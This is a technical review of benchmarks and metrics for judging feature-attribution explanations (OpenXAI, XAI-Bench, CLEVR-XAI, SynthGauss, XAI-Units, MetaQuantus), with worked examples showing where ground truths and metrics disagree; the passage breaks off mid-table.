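fairness gap = | average score for the majority − average score for the minority |

If attributions were much more faithful for men than for women, a bank's explanations would mislead its female customers more often than its male customers. But a small gap is good only when the scores are also good, because random attributions are equally useless for everyone and should have almost no gap. In the 2022 paper, Gradient x Input had the smallest PGU gaps on the two datasets examined in detail, but it did poorly on faithfulness and stability.

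The 2022 paper lists 22 metrics: eight for faithfulness, three for stability, and a fairness version of each of these eleven. Some overlap. For example, RRS and ROS are identical for every method on logistic regression models, because these models have no hidden layer.

### The results on home loans

HELOC is a dataset of 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each applicant has 23 features, and the model predicts whether they will repay within two years. The logistic regression gets about 72% of its predictions right. In the March 2024 revision, Agarwal and colleagues report these scores for it:

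| Method | Feature agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 |

At face value, the table shows that Gradient is perfect and SHAP is hardly better than guessing. Each metric also seems to corroborate the other, because feature agreement uses the coefficients and PGI uses only the model's output. A bank that read this table would probably stop using SHAP.

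That would be a mistake, because SHAP isn't designed to find the coefficients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, defines it as one of a family of methods whose attributions add up to approximately the model's output. The completeness test showed that the contributions in the example meet this requirement and the coefficients don't. A SHAP calculation that matched the coefficients would usually be faulty.

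The scores for Gradient x Input support this reading. For a linear score, it computes the contributions exactly, without sampling or approximation. On the Pima diabetes dataset, its feature agreement is 0.195 and its PGI is 0.015, the same as SHAP's. On the Framingham heart study dataset, the two methods score 0.472 and 0.475 for feature agreement, and both have a PGI of 0.029. SHAP's low scores are therefore close to what correct contributions get on this test.

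The agreement scores probably reflect only the top quarter of the features, although the paper describes them as covering every possible k. A random ranking shares k/23 of its top k features with the truth on average. This comes to 0.52 over all values of k from 1 to 23, and to 0.15 over k from 1 to 6, the top quarter, which matches the reported 0.149. The scores are also not comparable with those in the 2022 version, which had 0.957 for Gradient, 0.586 for SHAP and 0.498 for random on the same dataset, and whose method of averaging seems to have capped a perfect score at 22/23.

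### Why PGI favours the coefficients

PGI appears to be independent evidence, but on a logistic regression it has to favour the coefficients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a feature by about 0.08 on average. In the example, this moves the score by 0.16 if the feature is a and by 0.08 if it is b. The value of b, which is why b contributes so much, plays no part in the calculation. For a linear score with the same independent noise on every feature, the general formula is:

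average movement = 0.08 × √( Σ wᵢ² ), summed over the features with noise

The sum is largest when the top k features are those with the largest coefficients. Converting the score to a probability compresses the movements but doesn't change which features produce the largest one. So for continuous features, no ranking can score higher on PGI than ranking by coefficient, except by chance in the sampling. Gradient was bound to reach roughly the maximum for the HELOC model, which is its score of 0.076.

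Removing features gives the opposite result:

| Test on the example, with k = 1 | Gradient (picks a) | Gradient x Input (picks b) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the chosen feature (PGI, higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Noise on the other two (PGU, lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Setting the chosen feature to zero (higher is better) | 1 | 4 |

This happens because the noise is the same size for every feature, whereas setting a feature to zero moves it by its own value. On a linear model, larger noise would favour *a* just as much. The size of the noise starts to matter when the slopes change from place to place, as they do in a neural network.

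PGI separates the methods less sharply on the neural networks. For the Pima network, Gradient has a PGI of 0.074, Gradient x Input 0.070, SHAP 0.056 and random 0.034. On the logistic regression for the same data, Gradient x Input was much closer to random than to Gradient. The neural network results can't come from the formula above, so they are more informative about the methods, although PGI with small noise still mostly measures slopes.

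### Settings that decide the ranking

Integrated Gradients also gets perfect agreement scores in OpenXAI. This is unexpected, because on a linear model with a baseline of zero, its standard form gives the contributions and should score about the same as Gradient x Input. According to the appendix, Agarwal and colleagues ran it with the option `multiply_by_inputs` set to False, which leaves out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. With this setting, the method returns the coefficients of a linear model.

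Setting the option to True would lower feature agreement for Integrated Gradients on Pima from 1.000 to about the same score as Gradient x Input (0.195). The default version also does not satisfy completeness. Both versions are useful, but the results table uses only the name "Integrated Gradients", so readers may well apply the conclusion to the standard version.

OpenXAI's settings also make LIME estimate slopes, because it samples points close to the input and fits a regression on the features' actual values. LIME scores 0.985 for feature agreement on Pima and 0.971 on Framingham. So Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME all return slopes or estimates of them and score well, while SHAP and Gradient x Input return contributions and score badly. The comparison mainly detects which quantity each method computes, which a reader could learn from the method's documentation.

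The agreement metrics are more useful for comparing methods that compute the same quantity. LIME's scores show that its sampling recovers the coefficients of a small logistic regression with few errors, which may be useful to LIME users.

### The case for contributions

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects to OpenXAI's choice of ground truth. The "blame problem" is that the model, rather than the explanation, may be responsible for a bad score. Suppose LIME highlights the body of a bird in a photograph, a tester blanks out the body, and the network still predicts "bird". LIME then scores badly, although the network may simply be making a poor prediction on an unusual picture. Akhavan Rahnama finds the same ambiguity in stability tests, artificial data, tests that randomize the model's weights, and comparisons with human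 judgement. He argues that only ground truth read directly from an interpretable model avoids it.

OpenXAI's logistic regressions qualify, and in this respect he approves of the approach. His complaint is that the coefficients are the same for every applicant. He regards them as a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole, whereas SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time. He prefers the contributions, which come from writing logistic regression in terms of the log odds:

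log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Each term wᵢxᵢ is the true contribution of one feature for one input. The sum also includes a constant term, which belongs to no feature. One example of the difference is a logistic regression trained on 1,000 artificial points whose labels depend on 2x₀ − x₁. OpenXAI's ground truth, the vector of coefficients, is the same at every point, while the vector of contributions changes direction from point to point.

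His objection seems reasonable in a lending case. Suppose missed payments have the largest coefficient in a bank's model, and the model rejects an applicant who has never missed one. An explanation based on coefficients would rank missed payments first, while one based on contributions would give them zero, which is closer to what most people would mean by a reason.

His argument that a local explanation ought to differ between inputs is weaker. One more unit of feature a changes a linear model's output by the same amount for everybody, so an explanation of that effect should be the same for everybody. An applicant who asks what to change before reapplying needs the coefficients and some idea of which features they can change and by how much.

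A feature's contribution also depends on where its scale starts, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. If a bank recorded b as the difference from 4 and adjusted the constant term to match, b's contribution would drop to zero without changing the predictions. Akhavan Rahnama criticises tests that replace features with their average, because a feature already at its average gets no importance. His own definition has the same problem when a feature's value is zero, which in OpenXAI is the lowest value in the data because of the rescaling.

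Coefficients don't change when the starting point moves, but they do depend on the units. After OpenXAI's rescaling, a coefficient gives the effect of moving a feature from its lowest to its highest recorded value. A single applicant with a very high income would stretch that range and make the income coefficient larger, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

The March 2024 revision of OpenXAI came out after this criticism and still uses the coefficients. The best defence of this choice is that the coefficients correctly describe how the model responds to changes in its inputs, and that a single benchmark need not cover every question.

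That supports treating the coefficients as one kind of ground truth, but it doesn't justify scoring SHAP against them. A fairer design would compare slope methods with the coefficients and contribution methods with the contributions, much as "On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" recommended comparing each type of attribution separately.

### When contributions are the ground truth

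Other researchers used contributions before OpenXAI appeared. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) extracts them from the log odds of two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, and compares them with the output of LIME and SHAP.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) runs a similar test on artificial models built by adding up known effects, some of which involve several features at once. SHAP's attributions were closer to the truth in both size and direction than those of its competitors, including LIME. LIME failed to produce explanations for a substantial share of the models. Its average error seemed to fall as the number of features grew, because only the simpler models remained in the average.

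SHAP thus ranks near the bottom in OpenXAI but at the top in this test. This is partly because the test treats contributions as the truth, and SHAP is designed to estimate contributions. But the test also finds real errors, which grew for every method, including SHAP, as the models gained more features and interactions between them. A test on a plain logistic regression can't reveal this weakness, because the features in the model's score don't interact.

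Even after researchers agree on the true attribution, they have to choose how to measure an explanation's distance from it. Akhavan Rahnama warns that this choice can change which explanation ranks best, but his numerical example doesn't show this. He compares two attributions with a known truth and writes that one scores better on rank correlation and the other on Euclidean and cosine similarity. In the figures he prints, the same attribution scores better on all three measures. He seems to have read a distance, where smaller is better, as a similarity.

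The warning itself is correct, and the three-feature model provides an example that works. Take the contributions (1, 4, −0.5) as the truth, and compare Gradient's list with a list that doubles every contribution:

| Measure | Doubled contributions (2, 8, −1) | Gradient (2, 1, −0.5) | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 4.15 | 3.16 | Gradient |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 1 | 0.66 | Doubled contributions |
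| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 | Doubled contributions |

Euclidean distance penalises the doubled list for its size, which the other two measures ignore. Akhavan Rahnama suggests rank-based measures for tabular data, because people usually see the features as a sorted list. He also concedes that a method can explain a logistic regression accurately and still fail on a neural network, a limit that applies to OpenXAI as much as to his own proposal.

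### Errors in the 2022 results

Some of the first published results can't be right. PGI depends only on which features are in an attribution's top k, so two methods that rank the features identically must get the same PGI, apart from sampling noise. In the 2022 results for HELOC, Gradient and SmoothGrad both ranked the features exactly as the coefficients do, but their PGIs were 0.131 and 0.177 respectively, with standard errors that round to zero.

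The likely cause is how the code handled plus and minus signs. On a logistic regression, both methods return the coefficients multiplied by a positive number, so their signs should match the true ones. However, their sign agreement was only 0.469 and 0.274, when a perfect score was 0.957. If the PGI code picked the top features without taking absolute values first, it would have chosen different features for the two methods.

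This undermines two of the paper's findings. Agarwal and colleagues concluded in 2022 that SmoothGrad was the most faithful method overall and that LIME was much better than the others at getting signs right. In the March 2024 results for logistic regression on Pima and Framingham, Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients tie on every faithfulness metric. All three have perfect sign agreement, and LIME is slightly behind.

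The 2022 paper also reports that LIME was considerably more faithful than other methods on HELOC. But in its table, LIME has the lowest PGI and the highest PGU, the worst score on both. OpenXAI's public leaderboard shows the same numbers with the two columns swapped, so LIME looks best. The error is probably in the leaderboard, because SmoothGrad has the highest PGI and the lowest PGU on all five other logistic regressions, and the swap makes it the worst on HELOC.

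### Leaderboards and maintenance

The 2022 conference abstract of *OpenXAI* announced 22 metrics and the first public leaderboards for explanation methods, and promised regular updates with text and image datasets. Researchers could submit a new method with its code, and the team would check the results before adding them to the leaderboards.

The abstract of the March 2024 revision mentions eleven metrics, probably because it no longer counts the fairness versions separately. The revision also changed the stability formulas. The original formulas divided the change in each feature's attribution by the attribution itself, so a single feature with an attribution near zero could dominate the score.

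The public site did not reflect these changes. In January 2026 the leaderboard still had the 2022 scores for the six original methods on the six original tabular datasets, with no outside submissions. One column, for fairness in output stability on the Adult Income network, still read "TBD". The leaderboard also still described stability scores closer to zero as better. As of November 2025, OpenXAI's *quick start* page covered the 2022 version of the code.

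The code seems dormant. In March 2026, *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, listed the last change as a year old, with no new issues or proposed changes in the previous month. The software is still free, and its fixed datasets and models are convenient for repeating an experiment. Anyone who wants to cite a ranking should rerun the benchmark with the current code, because the leaderboard scores predate the corrections.

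## Building datasets where the right explanation is known

OpenXAI can treat a model's coefficients as the correct explanation only for simple models such as logistic regression. To test explanations of more complex models, some researchers generate artificial data with a rule they choose, such as one in which two of ten features determine the label. Then they train a model on the data and check whether an attribution method ranks those two features highest.

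Because the designer of a synthetic dataset decides which features matter, researchers can check an attribution against a known answer instead of inferring its quality from how the model's output changes when pixels are removed. Designers can also change one property of the data at a time. For example, they can double the correlation between age and income in artificial customer data, which a bank can't do with its real customers, to see which explanation methods fail.

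The main weakness of this approach is that the designer controls the data, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model. The benchmarks below differ mostly in how they connect the data to the model.

### XAI-Bench: tables with a known distribution

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic tabular datasets. It usually draws the features from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, in which each feature follows a bell curve and the user sets the correlation ρ between every pair. A formula, which can be linear, step-shaped or a sum of curves, then turns the features into a label. The user trains a linear regression, a decision tree or a neural network on this data.

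Knowing the distribution matters because of how Shapley values work. The calculation needs the model's expected output when only some of the features, S, are known:

v(S) = average of f(x′) over inputs x′ that match x on the features in S

On real data, estimating this average for a 52-year-old applicant with four credit cards and a particular income requires many similar applicants, and there may be none. For Gaussian data, a formula gives the exact distribution of the missing features. XAI-Bench can therefore compute the true Shapley values, and its GT-Shapley metric is the correlation between those values and an attribution. The Shapley values are computed for the trained model f, not for the rule that produced the labels, so if a network has learned the wrong rule, its Shapley values describe that rule.

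There are still two ways to fill in the missing features. Suppose a model returns its first feature, f = x₁, and doesn't use x₂. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and both equal 1 for this input. If the calculation uses the correlation, the expected value of x₁ given only x₂ = 1 is 0.5, so x₂ appears to provide part of the answer. Averaging over both orders of adding the features then gives attributions of 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. If the calculation treats the features as independent, the attributions are 1 and 0.

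Researchers call the attributions (0.75, 0.25) "true to the data" and (1, 0) "true to the model". Liu and colleagues recommend attributions that are true to the model when explaining why the model denied a loan, and attributions that are true to the data when looking for the genes behind a patient's response to a drug.

One experiment used a neural network trained on curved data with ρ = 0.5. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features, had a GT-Shapley score of 0.93. SHAP scored 0.81, LIME 0.71 and random attributions about zero. SHAPR's lead is good evidence that its correction for dependence works, though the test favors SHAPR, which was designed to estimate the quantity that GT-Shapley treats as the truth.

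They also varied the correlation between features and scored the methods with a faithfulness metric, which correlates each attribution with the change in output when that one feature is missing. On linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. Part of this decline probably comes from the metric. When features are almost copies of each other, the others nearly determine the missing one, so the expected output barely changes whichever feature is missing.

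To make the data more realistic, Liu and colleagues built an artificial copy of a wine dataset. They kept the correlations between its 11 chemical measurements and labelled each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the real and artificial distributions differed by about 0.20 for the features and 0.23 for the ratings. Liu and colleagues called this a good fit but acknowledged a trade-off between realism and a known answer. The number of features is also limited, because computing exact Shapley values requires every combination of them. There are 2,048 combinations for the 11 wine features and more than a million for 20 features, so the method can't work on the pixels of a photograph.

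### CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds: images with known parts

For images, designers usually mark the region that should matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that drew the scene has the sphere's position, so it can produce a mask of exactly the sphere's pixels. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones.

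One of its two metrics is relevance mass accuracy, which Quantus also includes. The other, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the sphere covers 500 pixels and 400 of the top 500 are on it, the score is 0.8.

Several design choices make it likely that the network uses the object in question. The background is plain, the objects' positions are random, and different questions about the same scene require different objects. Another mask covers all the objects and helps to identify a method that merely outlines everything, since such a method would score well on this mask and badly on the mask of the sphere.

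The relevant pixels are harder to define for the complex questions. If a question asks about objects of the same size as a small brown sphere, the relevant pixels could cover the sphere alone, the sphere and the objects of that size, or every object involved in any step of the reasoning. Arras and colleagues saw no single way to define the relevant objects, so they made a separate mask for each interpretation.

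Even for simple questions, the mask assumes that the network uses only the object's own pixels. Arras and colleagues produced the masks by drawing each scene again with the lights off, so an object's shadow falls outside its mask. A network could use the shadow to recognise a shape, and a faithful heatmap would then lose points for highlighting it.

They compared ten explanation methods on one network, and some of the results contradicted earlier comparisons. But they reported each method's best result after tuning it on the benchmark itself, and some methods had far more options to tune. SmoothGrad had up to 800 combinations of settings (four variants, five noise levels, four sample sizes and ten ways of combining the colour channels), while Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, had three. They also dropped the cases where Grad-CAM returned an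 empty heatmap, which removes some of its failures from the average. A user without an answer key can't choose settings this way, so the ranking may not hold in practice.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the network uses instead of assuming it. Its software draws cartoon birds from separate parts, such as beaks, wings and feet, and can draw the same bird without its beak. The drop in the network's output shows how much the network relied on the beak. The study scored 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Removing a part cleanly avoids the black holes that pixel removal leaves in a photograph, although a bird with no beak is still an unusual input for a network trained only on complete birds. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify the species, removing only one doesn't change the output, so the measurement can also miss that the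 network uses them.

### When the model learns a different rule

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised the central objection to benchmarks of this kind, that a trained model may not use the features the designer intended. The paper is about graph neural networks, which make predictions from points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a typical benchmark, the designer attaches a small shape, such as a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), to a random graph and treats that shape as the correct explanation.

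*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises four ways in which this can fail:

- The model may predict one class by default and look only for evidence of the other.
- Part of the shape may be enough for a correct prediction.
- A trivial explanation, such as the nearest neighbours of a point, may match the designer's answer by luck.
- The model may simply be bad at the task.

Later studies found that a network can predict the right class without using the whole designed explanation. *DT+GNN* (2022) built a graph network that people can read directly and trained it on graphs that contain either a house or a cycle. The network learned to recognize only houses and classified everything else as a cycle, so the designed explanation was correct for houses but wrong for cycles. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that a square or a triangle led to the right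 prediction about as reliably as the full house. An explanation that highlights only the triangle would score lower for omitting the rest of the house, even though the network may not need it.

The same problem can occur in an ordinary table. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset with features A, B, C and D, where the label depends only on A and B, but C correlates with A and D with B. To take the simplest case, let the label be 1 whenever A + B is above 1, and let C and D be exact copies of A and B. Two models can then be equally accurate:

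| Model | Accuracy | Features it uses | Designer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B > 1 | 100% | A and B | A and B |
| C + D > 1 | 100% | C and D | A and B |

For the model that uses C and D, an attribution method that correctly reports them scores zero because neither feature is in the designer's answer, while a method that wrongly reports A and B gets a perfect score. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because both models predict every label correctly. If the copies were imperfect, the second model would make some mistakes but could still be very accurate.

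Allowing several correct answers solves part of the problem. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) compare an explanation with every valid answer and keep the best match. For example, in a dataset of molecules that cause mutations, a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups counts as correct. They also provide a generator of artificial graphs intended to avoid the problems Faber and colleagues identified. On these graphs, eight explanation methods did better when the answer was small, with unfaithfulness scores about 60% lower for triangles than for house shapes. But accepting several answers creates a new error, because an explanation can pass by naming a valid clue that the model didn't use.

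In the OpenXAI paper, Agarwal and colleagues also apply the objection to XAI-Bench, arguing that models trained on its data may not follow its ground truth. The criticism would be right if XAI-Bench compared attributions with its labelling formula, but GT-Shapley computes the Shapley values from the trained model. If a model used C and D, its true-to-the-model Shapley values would reflect that.

### SynthGauss: data meant to permit only one rule

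OpenXAI's own answer is SynthGauss, an artificial dataset from which, its designers argue, an accurate model can learn only the intended rule. The default version has 20 features and ten clusters of points:

1. Place each cluster's centre six units from zero along a different feature, at (6, 0, 0, …), (0, 6, 0, …) and so on.
2. Scatter points around each centre, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 on every feature.
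3. For each cluster, choose at random which features count. Each has a one in four chance, so about five count. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the cluster's mask, which serves as the correct explanation for every point in it.
4. Draw a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature, and compute the label from the weighted sum of the features in the mask.

The paper supports this design with a theorem. If the features are independent, the clusters are far apart and each cluster has a unique correct explanation, then the most accurate model follows that explanation in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently from the labelling rule in some cluster, a model that ranked them correctly would be more accurate.

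The weak step is the claim that the replacement would be more accurate. In a cluster centred at a = 6 and b = 0, where the label is 1 whenever a + 0.5b is positive, the sum averages 6 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so fewer than one point in ten million has the label 0. A model that predicts 1 for the whole cluster is almost always right there without using a or b within the cluster, but the mask would still list both. Some SynthGauss clusters could resemble this one, because the feature near 6 has a one in four chance of being in the mask.

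SynthGauss doesn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Its features are independent within each cluster but not across the dataset, since a point with a value near 6 on one feature almost certainly has no value near 6 on another. The clusters can also make features outside the mask useful to the model. To apply the first cluster's weights, a model has to identify the points in that cluster, and the best clue is a value near 6 on the first feature, which has a three in four chance of being outside the mask. An attribution based on slopes may correctly assign this feature no importance, because small changes don't move the point out of the cluster. But a method that sets the feature to zero does move the point out, and may correctly find a large effect.

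The theorem also may not apply to real models. It covers the most accurate model, but the paper's main text extends it to "any accurate model". OpenXAI's neural network gets about 90% of SynthGauss labels right and its logistic regression about 82%. The logistic regression uses one set of coefficients for all ten clusters, so it can't represent a different mask for each.

None of this affects the published results, because OpenXAI doesn't score attributions against the masks. It runs the same tests on SynthGauss as on its real datasets.

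The theorem's assumptions also exclude many of the conditions that make real models hard to explain. In loan data, income correlates with credit limit, groups of applicants overlap, and several rules may predict repayment equally well. XAI-Bench found that attribution methods had trouble when features were correlated, but SynthGauss by default removes correlation within each cluster. Good results on SynthGauss would be a reasonable minimum requirement for a method, but little evidence of how it would perform on loan applications.

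### XAI-Units: building the model too

The most direct way to close the gap between data and model is to set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that researchers know what it computes. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes this approach, pairing artificial datasets with models whose internal workings are known. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between features, one feature cancelling another or a sudden jump in the output. The name comes from unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time.

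Faber and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to such a benchmark, because the model implements the intended rule exactly. A method that fails on a model this simple has a fault, or at least a limitation, that its users should know about. Passing is weaker evidence, because a network with hand-set weights may work very differently from one that has learned millions of weights.

As with the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), knowing the model doesn't always determine the attribution. Suppose a designer builds the network f = ReLU(a − 10c), where a lies between 0 and 1 and c is a switch that cancels a when it is on. For a = 0.6 and c = 1, the output is zero. With a baseline of zero for both features, the methods give these results:

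| Method | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient x Input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The first three methods give every feature a value of zero because the output is flat at this input and along the whole straight path from the baseline. The Shapley calculation includes the case where a is present and c is absent, so its values reflect that a would raise the output and c prevents this. They are more useful to someone who wants to know why the output is zero. But all four lists satisfy completeness, because each adds up to the change in output, which is zero. The designer therefore has to specify which result counts as correct.

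### Should a feature that cancels noise get credit?

There is a related disagreement that no amount of knowledge about the model can settle. Suppose a sensor records a signal plus some noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

a = signal + noise

b = noise

The task is to predict the signal. The best model is a − b, which removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly. Feature b has a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to a's weight of 1, although b alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable.

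If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, then a is 5, b is 2 and the model correctly returns 3. Gradient gives (1, −1) for a and b, and Gradient x Input gives (5, −2). Setting b to zero raises the output to 5, an error of 2. By all three tests, the model's output depends on b.

*EXACT* (2024), a paper on a platform for benchmarking explanations, argues for defining importance by the data instead. It claims that people can't understand a model with several inputs without knowing the distribution of its training data. If a feature must be associated with the target by itself to count as important, b should get zero, and attribution methods that highlight b are wrong.

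The argument is strongest when people use explanations to learn about the world. If a and b are electrodes on a patient's head and the model detects a disease, a doctor who sees b highlighted may conclude that the disease affects the brain near b, when b only picks up interference. But an attribution of zero for b would mislead an engineer who maintains the system, because the predictions will go wrong if b fails.

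An attribution method that claims to describe a model seems correct to give b credit, because the model uses b. The mistake is to read that credit as evidence that b is related to the disease. A benchmark that gives b zero importance tests whether an explanation can safely be read that way, which is worth testing but is a different property from describing the model accurately.

Making Shapley values "true to the data" doesn't resolve the dispute. If the signal and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the version that allows for correlation assigns 2.75 to a and 0.25 to b in this example. The value for b is much closer to zero than −2 and has the opposite sign, but it still isn't zero. This is because knowing b improves the prediction when a is already known, and Shapley values include that improvement.

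### Using known answers to test the metrics

A benchmark with a known answer can test metrics as well as attribution methods. If an attribution is close to the truth and a metric gives it a bad score, the metric may be flawed. XAI-Bench allows a simple version of this test because Liu and colleagues scored the same methods with GT-Shapley and four other metrics. However, they didn't present the results as a validation of those metrics.

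The metrics besides faithfulness are infidelity, monotonicity and ROAR. Monotonicity adds features in order of importance and is meant to check that each changes the output more than the next. ROAR removes the top features and retrains the model. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and GT-Shapley, calculated from the published average scores of six or seven methods, including the random control.

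| Metric | Curved data, neural network | Artificial wine data, decision tree | Artificial forest-fire data, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Infidelity | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Monotonicity | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Faithfulness is the only metric that consistently agrees well with the Shapley values, partly because both fill in missing features from the same known distribution. ROAR's ranking of the methods nearly matches GT-Shapley's on the curved data but is almost unrelated to it on the wine data. SHAPR came closest to the true Shapley values there, with a correlation of 0.945, but had the lowest ROAR score, below random attributions. The individual correlations between metrics are rough, because with so few methods one reversal like this changes them a lot.

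A more basic problem with monotonicity is that it barely separates the methods from random attributions on the curved data. All the scores lie between 0.517 and 0.562, and random attributions get 0.525, ahead of LIME. The highest score goes to breakDown, which had the worst GT-Shapley score (−0.127). Liu and colleagues suggest that breakDown suits this metric because it also selects features by their effect on the output, but this doesn't explain why it comes last on monotonicity for the wine data. The paper also defines monotonicity inconsistently. Its text counts cases where a more important feature has a larger effect than the next one, while its formula counts cases where the effect is smaller or equal.

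These comparisons take Shapley values as the truth, so a low correlation could mean that a metric measures something else, not that it is broken. But monotonicity barely separates SHAPR from random numbers, which is worrying for anyone who uses it to choose between methods.

Graph researchers have tested metrics more deliberately. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) proposes a metric that combines two checks: whether the explanation alone preserves the prediction, and whether removing it changes the prediction. On three datasets built with known correct explanations, the metric's ranking of methods had a strong positive correlation with how accurately they recovered those explanations. The paper concludes that people can rely on the metric when the correct explanation is unknown. The result is encouraging for similar graphs, but three datasets with small, distinct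 shapes are limited evidence that the metric works elsewhere.

Faber and colleagues' objection also limits what such a test can detect. If a metric disagrees with the designed answer, the metric may be bad, or it may be correct because the model learned a different rule. Testing on a model with hand-set weights would remove that ambiguity.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) adds a useful control to this kind of test. Alongside the explanation methods and a random one, it scores the designed answer and its inverse, which swaps link importances of 0 and 1. If a model uses the designed shape, a metric that scores the inverse above the answer has failed.

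## Testing whether a metric is reliable: MetaQuantus and the randomisation test

Benchmarks with known correct attributions mostly use artificial data or small purpose-built models. Some researchers therefore look for ways to test a metric on ordinary trained networks, where the correct attribution is unknown. They argue that a metric should pass such tests before anyone uses it to choose an attribution method.

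### The case for testing metrics first

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. They then scored three attribution methods with two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. One metric ranked the Gradient method first and the other ranked it last.

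If one of these metrics changes its ranking whenever the image changes imperceptibly, the user has a reason to rely on the other. This matters even to people who prefer to use many metrics, because a metric that ranks methods almost at random adds noise to the comparison.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) went through 1,459 papers for *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review from DFKI, and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. They sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness, and left out four metrics they considered flawed or irrelevant to any quality an explanation should have. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

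The review classifies the metrics but doesn't test them, leaving to future work how they behave in practice and when they agree or contradict each other. Users still have to pick from hundreds of metrics without knowing which ones work. For now, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several metrics, varying the settings and including a random control, much as the Quantus developers do.

### What researchers can check without the right answer

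Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a free library for testing metrics, around the argument that a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, can't be tested directly. A model makes a prediction from an input, an attribution method explains the prediction, and the metric scores the attribution. People can check the input and the prediction, because they know what is in the image and can see what the model predicted, but they can't check whether the attribution is correct, so they can't check whether its score is right either.

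Reliability is easier to study because a researcher can keep the attribution method and the metric fixed, alter the input or the model by a controlled amount, and see how the scores change.

The argument holds for ordinary networks but not for every model. Networks with hand-set weights, like those in XAI-Units, sometimes have a correct attribution, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of a model would provide one. Other researchers have tested metrics on explanations of known quality. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics. MetaQuantus has the advantage of working on the user's own model.

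### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

A good metric should give much the same results after a small change and clearly different results after a disruptive one. MetaQuantus counts a change as small if the model still predicts the same class, and as disruptive if the prediction switches. The paper suggests settings such as these:

| Change | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 | Multiply each weight by a random number that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 |
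| Disruptive | Add noise between 0 and 1 | The same, with a standard deviation of 2 |

After each change, MetaQuantus recomputes the attributions and scores them again. It repeats this several times and calculates four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

1. **Scores after small changes.** A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each image's score before and after the change. It returns a p-value, which is low if the scores moved mostly in one direction and high if the test finds no such shift. The result is the average p-value over the repeats.
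2. **Scores after disruptive changes.** The scores should now differ, so the result is 1 minus the average p-value.
3. **Rankings after small changes.** For each image, MetaQuantus ranks the attribution methods by score. The result is the share of ranks that stay the same.
4. **Rankings after disruptive changes.** The result is the share of scores that get worse.

The combined score is the average of the four:

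combined score = ¼ × [ p (small) + (1 − p (disruptive)) + ranks kept + scores worsened ]

The library runs the procedure once with changes to the input and once with changes to the weights. A metric's overall score is the average of the two results.

### An example of the ranking part

Suppose a metric gives three attribution methods scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on one image, where higher is better. The first row of the table comes from the paper, and the other two are invented.

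| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (rank) | 0.76 (2nd) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.66 (3rd) | |
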